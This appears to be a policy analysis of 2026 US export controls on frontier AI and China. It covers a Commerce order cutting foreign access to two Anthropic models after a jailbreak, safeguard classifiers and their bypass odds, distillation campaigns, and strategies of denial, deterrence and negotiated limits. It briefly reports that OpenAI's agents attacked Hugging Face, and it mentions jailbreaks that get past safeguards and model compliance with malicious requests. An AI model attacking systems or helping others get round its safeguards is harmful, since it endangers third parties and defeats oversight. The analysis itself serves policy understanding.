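Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. The company says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order couldn't keep this particular skill from Chinese military intelligence, which could have got it from a Chinese model.

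Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back on sale. The government may also have feared that a minor jailbreak would lead to a worse one that exposed everything Mythos 5 can do. But that fear doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to approved users. The Commerce Department hasn't published its evaluation, so outsiders can't settle the question.

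Before Lutnick lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But if an attacker could keep trying, and each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Anthropic would probably notice the attempts, and it says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

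Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share reports of serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. One criterion is how much the jailbreak adds to what other tools can already do. The Amazon technique would score low on that criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

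Lutnick cited some of these promises when he lifted the controls, and he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). None of the published terms specifically concerned China or required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. The government used a law about foreign access to get Anthropic to repair a safeguard that applies to all its users.

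### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried a different approach in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined limits on chip exports with the first American controls on model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model to most countries if training it had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took five times as many operations.

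The rule had large exemptions. It did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. A strong open release, apparently even a Chinese one, could therefore have exempted some American models. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could also have moved controlled weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

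Under these rules, an American developer could have run its best model in a data centre in Brazil if the building met BIS's security standards. To run it in Shanghai, the developer would have needed a licence, which BIS would presumably have refused. But if a customer in Shanghai had sent a question to a server in Virginia, the control on weights wouldn't have applied, because the weights would have stayed in Virginia.

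The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would also have covered model weights produced abroad with advanced chips that are subject to American export rules. A Chinese company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to another country. It is hard to see how the bureau would have enforced this, and no released Chinese model has come close to 10²⁶ operations.

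Companies were to begin complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect, although many people have described it as rescinded in 2025. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the control on weights.

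A licence requirement for closed weights therefore still existed in June 2026, but it would have been of little use to Lutnick because Fable 5's customers never receive its weights.

### What each control can stop

The American government and American companies have used or tried four kinds of restriction to keep frontier AI from Chinese developers.

| Restriction | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
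|---|---|---|
| Licence for exporting closed weights | A developer placing its best model in an untrusted data centre abroad | Theft, use over the internet, distillation, open models |
| Licence for foreign access to a model | Use by foreigners whom the provider can identify | False accounts, answers already saved, other models |
| Company bans on Chinese customers | Ordinary sales to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries | False accounts, companies without such a ban |
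| Controls on chips | Large training runs, and serving a model to many people | Better methods, smuggled or Chinese chips, small-scale use |

If a Chinese intelligence agency stole Fable 5's weights, neither an access order nor a company ban would affect the copy. A licence requirement wouldn't have prevented the theft either, because the agency wouldn't have applied for a licence, but the Diffusion Rule's security standards might have made weights stored abroad harder to steal. Chip controls would still limit how many people could use the stolen model.

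Controls on weights don't affect a company like Alibaba, which wants a model's answers to train on, and chip controls limit only what it can do with those answers. Of these measures, only a restriction on access addresses the collection of answers. But the June order covered just two models, and the Opus models that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted remained on sale throughout.

### Company bans as a policy tool

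Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies, wherever they were, so no Chinese customer that it knew of lost access to Fable 5 because of the order. But under the order, Anthropic could have faced criminal charges for serving foreign users without a licence, whereas a Chinese company that gets around Anthropic's own ban has broken a contract. The threat of charges would give a provider a stronger reason to look for hidden Chinese users, but it would not help the provider find those behind transfer stations.

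The company bans probably do more to keep American models out of Chinese products than to keep their outputs out of Chinese training data. The bans didn't prevent the distillation campaigns, but the distillers had to use accounts that Anthropic could close at any time, and a business in China can't safely build a product on such access.

Providers seem to have had more success by looking at what users do. The large drop in extraction that Anthropic reported in October came from detecting and frustrating attempts to extract reasoning, which did not require knowing anyone's nationality. These are also Anthropic's own figures, but they suggest that a government worried about distillation would gain more from requiring such defences at every American provider than from requiring passport checks.

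A ban is also voluntary, so a company that needs revenue can drop it, and a company that keeps it loses sales to competitors without one. The government could apply the same rule to all providers by requiring a licence to serve companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, the test that BIS uses in its remote access rule. Chinese developers would still find ways around it, but customers in allied countries would keep their access.

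### Checking nationality

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't reveal citizenship. A user's location couldn't show whether the order applied to them either, because it covered foreigners in the United States and exempted Americans abroad.

Checking every user's passport would solve only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig points out that many people use a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or autonomous agents that send it requests. Suppose an American bank has built Fable 5 into its customer service software. Anthropic sees only the bank's account, so the bank would have to find out which employees are foreign and keep their requests away from the model. If the software always switches to the newest Claude model, the bank might not know it was using Fable 5.

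A rule based on where a company has its headquarters is easier to apply, because the provider checks one business instead of all its staff. It doesn't help with a company that hides its owners.

### The cost to allies and defenders

The order applied the same restrictions to a British hospital as to a Chinese intelligence officer. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, exempted many companies based in allied countries.

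Some people abroad responded by calling for less dependence on American technology. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported fears of a "kill switch" in American hands. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate move against Europe or other allies. He is probably right, but whatever the motive, a European company that lost access to its best model on a Friday evening has reason to keep a replacement ready. A Chinese model could serve as that replacement, because the US government can't cut off a model the company has already downloaded.

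The order also took both models away from people who defend computer systems. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected, according to Baran. Defenders and attackers may both ask a model to find flaws in a program, so it is hard to block attackers without also blocking defenders. Rasser (2026) says in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies for such cases. One such remedy would have been to require Anthropic to block certain cyber tasks until the new classifier was ready.

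### The legal objections

The main objection to the June order is that using a model is not an export. An export means sending something abroad, and a deemed export means releasing technology or source code to a foreigner. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that using Fable 5 is neither, because users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, architecture or code. The Remote Access Security Act and BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, which raise doubts about the rule on rented chips, also count against the order.

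Harvard Law Review expects the department to answer that access amounts to release because a user can distill a model, extracting its abilities through its answers. The department doesn't seem to have made this argument in public. The reply is that the rules on deemed exports explicitly exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't count as release, distillation shouldn't either. This seems right, especially as distillation doesn't yield the weights.

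A better argument for the government is that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify restricting dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to stop them, which the government and Anthropic disagreed about. Rozenshtein calls the government's authority plausible overall, but doubts that remote use of a model is an export.

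The order was also much broader than the danger Lutnick described. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to people from every country. Mayer Brown thinks the reported cyber abilities gave him factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

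Other critics objected to the procedure. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them by the same standard. They asked for answers by 26 June, but no reply seems to be public.

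Equal treatment was a sensitive question because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and the company was fighting that in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right, which is some reason to suspect that politics played a part. But another American developer also released its new models to only a small group of partners that month, at the government's request, so officials' caution wasn't limited to Anthropic.

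### The government's replies

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the approvals that a licence does.

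This may be a sufficient answer for the regulation on military intelligence, but it less clearly covers the emerging technology provision, which has its own process. Kessler also told members of both parties who wanted general rules that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more security. He did expect the government to develop more rules on releases, and pointed to a 2 June executive order that sets up a voluntary system for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release.

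When Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. Companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily thus face the threat of such limits, and the November rescission of the Diffusion Rule did not remove that threat.

The courts may not rule soon on whether the threat is lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Lutnick lifted it a week later, so the court might dismiss the case without deciding whether he had the power to issue it. Another company in Anthropic's position would also have little to gain from suing, because a case can take a year or more and the model would probably be out of date by then.

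## Rival strategies for keeping or closing the lead

American measures against Chinese access to frontier AI have mostly come one at a time, often after a scandal or a strong Chinese release. Longer-term thinkers disagree about what the United States should aim for. Some want to deny China the means of catching up. Others would rather spread American technology around the world, deter Beijing with the threat of sabotage, or agree with it on limits.

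### Denial

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* makes the fullest case for denial. Anthropic wants the government to close the gaps in the chip controls and help stop the distillation campaigns. It thinks this could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Anthropic fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best models. Repression has always required many people, and powerful AI could do much of their work. Anthropic also thinks a close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip safety tests, and it already considers Chinese developers careless. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

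A policy that holds back Chinese competitors would also help Anthropic's business, so it is worth checking the 12 to 24 months against an outside estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Past progress suggests that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and IFP thinks distillation wins back half of it. If every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount (16 is four doublings), then without distillation

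lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

Ending distillation would therefore bring the lead to about the lower end of Anthropic's range. Also halving Chinese computing power would add only about three months, and a 24-month lead would require a computing-power ratio of about 170. These estimates rest on little data, but the upper end looks unattainable unless an advantage in chips compounds, as Anthropic expects, once models do much of the research themselves.

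American companies probably can't end distillation while they sell access to their models. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But ChinaTalk points out that when a model writes software, most of its actions, such as editing files and running tests, take place on the customer's machine, where the customer can see them. A Chinese developer can run the resulting code to see whether it works, then train a model on the code that works.

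The main practical objection to denial is that Beijing can retaliate. American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths for products such as precision-guided missiles, and American data centres use many Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Under a truce agreed in 2025, China keeps exporting rare earths in return for lower tariffs.

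Supporters of denial can reply that China would lose those lower tariffs if it retaliated, and that American pressure works best on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Critics also say controls push China to build its own chip industry, but Anthropic notes that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls.

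### Penalties for distillation

The White House science office, which Kratsios runs, published a memo on distillation campaigns in April 2026. By mid-May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to address them, according to Anthropic. In the Senate, Republican Bill Hagerty and Democrat Andy Kim have sponsored a sanctions bill. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

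On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert campaigns amounting to theft (Reuters). By mid-October, the government had listed nobody over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex in November, but over chips, and no Chinese developer seems to have faced a penalty for distillation since.

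The government had been avoiding such listings for some time. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reported in June that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had held off. According to its sources, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

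It isn't clear how much a listing would achieve, because a company that uses Claude through false accounts doesn't ask for a licence. The penalty would have to deter companies from doing so. It might deter Alibaba, which does a lot of business abroad, but would probably work less well on a start-up that earns most of its money in China. The government would also have to say what the offence was. Reuters notes that distillation isn't illegal, and Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that the campaigns are illegal, which suggests the current law leaves room for doubt.

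### Spreading American technology

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats open-weight models as strategically valuable because companies and universities around the world might adopt them as a standard. It also promotes exports of the whole American "technology stack", from chips to models.

Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar case for Meta a year earlier in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), arguing that China would probably steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mainly deprive start-ups and universities of access. The argument depends on how well companies protect their weights. The distillation campaigns also count against it, because they suggest that Chinese companies don't have Claude's weights.

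The weak point of this strategy is that it depends on companies giving away models that were very expensive to train. Meta itself offered Muse Spark only as a service, and customers who want the strongest open model now choose a Chinese one.

Defenders can answer that American technology also spreads when foreigners pay for it. Anthropic supports such exports, which don't put model weights on Chinese computers. It worries that without them, cheap Chinese models running on Huawei hardware will win much of the world market. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer. But sending more American chips abroad also creates more places from which someone could smuggle or rent them. Lutnick's order in June also showed foreign customers that they could lose access to an American model overnight.

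### Deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They assume that no great power would stand by while a rival approached an AI strong enough to dominate everyone else. They expect a threatened state to sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. If both sides know this, neither gains much from racing for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

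They also want to keep chips and weights away from terrorists and to make more chips in the United States. But by their reasoning, the commanding lead that Anthropic hopes for could be dangerous, because it would give China a reason to attack.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other's AI is, but AI progress is much harder to see than a missile launch. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag ranged from three to eight months, even though anyone could download the model. A government that misjudges a rival's progress might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

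One possible reply is that spies would notice a very large project, and that a cyberattack that only delays a training run is much less risky than an air strike. However, this reply holds only if American companies remain fairly easy to spy on and sabotage. Beijing can rely less on its ability to stop them as they get better at protecting their weights.

### China's position

Beijing's main answer to American controls is self-reliance. Its 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into factories, health care, research and government services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. A country can do much of this with models several months behind the best.

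Chinese officials stress self-reliance while calling for cooperation. After the American agencies' advisory in September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's progress reflected its own scientific strength, and that the two countries "should strengthen cooperation" (CNN). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the talk of distillation a deliberate attack on China's development.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's progress and uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The charge has some basis, because Anthropic openly wants a lead that lets democracies set the rules. But Beijing is itself drafting licence requirements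 for China's best models, and it kept out many of the American chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy.

In November China's Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the new rule on rented chips and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China can freeze a foreign company's assets in the country or ban it from trading there. It has mostly used these powers against defence companies with little Chinese business, as Mondaq's *China Tightens Sanctions And Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* explains. Such measures would hardly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't sell their models in China. Restrictions on rare earths are a more serious threat because they would affect the whole American economy.

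### The Trump–Xi talks and negotiated limits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their September meeting in Washington, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

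VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the consultant Paul Triolo expects one trigger for using the channel to be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. He thinks both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents.

Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He said Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoting Xi as saying that AI should remain under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes'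 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Nothing announced so far limits what either country may train. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't sign a deal to slow development if the deal would keep it in second place permanently. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to use threats to secure a mutual deal.

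Even with a willing partner, a limit on training compute would be hard to design. Suppose both countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which inspectors could perhaps verify by monitoring large data centres. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, two years later a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the estimated training compute of Kimi K3, would produce an equally good model. The two governments could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would have to monitor more data centres each time.

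| Strategy | Routes it would restrict | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Bought, smuggled and rented chips; distillation, in part | Open weights; know-how; Chinese chips; theft of weights, unless security improves |
| Spreading American technology | None directly, though it takes customers from Chinese developers | All of them, and open releases give Chinese developers more to download |
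| Deterrence | Very large training runs, in either country | Downloads, distillation, smaller runs and weights that someone has already copied |
| Negotiated limits | Large training runs, if inspectors can verify them | Better methods below the limit; distillation and theft, unless the agreement covers them |

### How much of the lead a slowdown would use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to use part of the lead over China to make AI safer. He calls on companies to slow down because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also asks governments to stop chip smuggling and distillation, and to keep the lead "as large as possible" (NDTV).

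Suppose American companies reach some critical capability in January 2029 instead of January 2028. If Chinese developers stay seven months behind the original date, they get there in August 2028, five months before the Americans. But they move as fast as they do partly because they follow American companies. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy American models, buy the same training data later at lower prices or pick up American ideas. They can't copy a capability that no American model has yet, so they might not reach it until February 2029, a month after the Americans.

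The table gives the American margin in months, calculated as the Chinese lag minus the American delay. A negative number means China gets there first.

| Chinese lag without a slowdown | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, if Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models | −5 | −17 |
| 13.5 months, if Chinese developers can't follow American ones | +1.5 | −10.5 |
| 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range | +12 | 0 |

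The assumptions in the middle row somewhat favour the United States, because Chinese developers would keep what they have already learned and could copy any models released along the way. Even with those assumptions, a one-year delay looks feasible only if the companies can prevent most copying, and a two-year delay requires a larger lead than the United States has.

The effect on the lead also depends on how American companies slow down. If they gave up half their computing power, they would lose about three months of lead, according to the formula above. If they finished models on time but tested them for six more months before release, distillers would get the models' answers six months later. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would therefore probably preserve the lead. But they would also make weight security more important, because the finished weights would sit on the companies' servers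 for longer, and a thief who copied them would have the model before any customer did.

Anthropic's steps so far are small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promises that the company won't use a new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and wants a law requiring waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. A six-week delay would use up only a small part of a seven-month lead.

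Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Over the six model generations he assumes, the waits would total only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The proposed law could use up the whole lead if each of these waits delayed the next model by its full length, but that is unlikely because staff would keep working.

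### Whether controls feed a race

Some critics think pursuing a large lead will prevent the agreement that a long slowdown would need. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects to be permanently weaker has good reason to spend more, steal more and keep inspectors out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's controls partly to a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Neither government can safely agree to a slowdown if both believe this.

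Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks with China go best when the American lead is large. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, partly agrees. He thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. This is compatible with Salib's argument, since a large lead might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but Beijing would still want terms that let it catch up eventually. The government could also keep all its export controls while dropping aggressively adversarial language. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the controls but doubts that such language leads to good outcomes (Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*).

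The events of 2026 don't settle the argument. The wish for good relations held back the controls at least as much as the controls damaged relations. Trump put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting, explaining, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there" (HeadTopics). Although the rule on rented chips came out that week anyway, Xi greeted Trump at the airport.

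Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks drawing out the talks was Xi's goal all along, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. If he is right, Beijing's willingness to keep talking is little evidence that China would accept limits on its own models.
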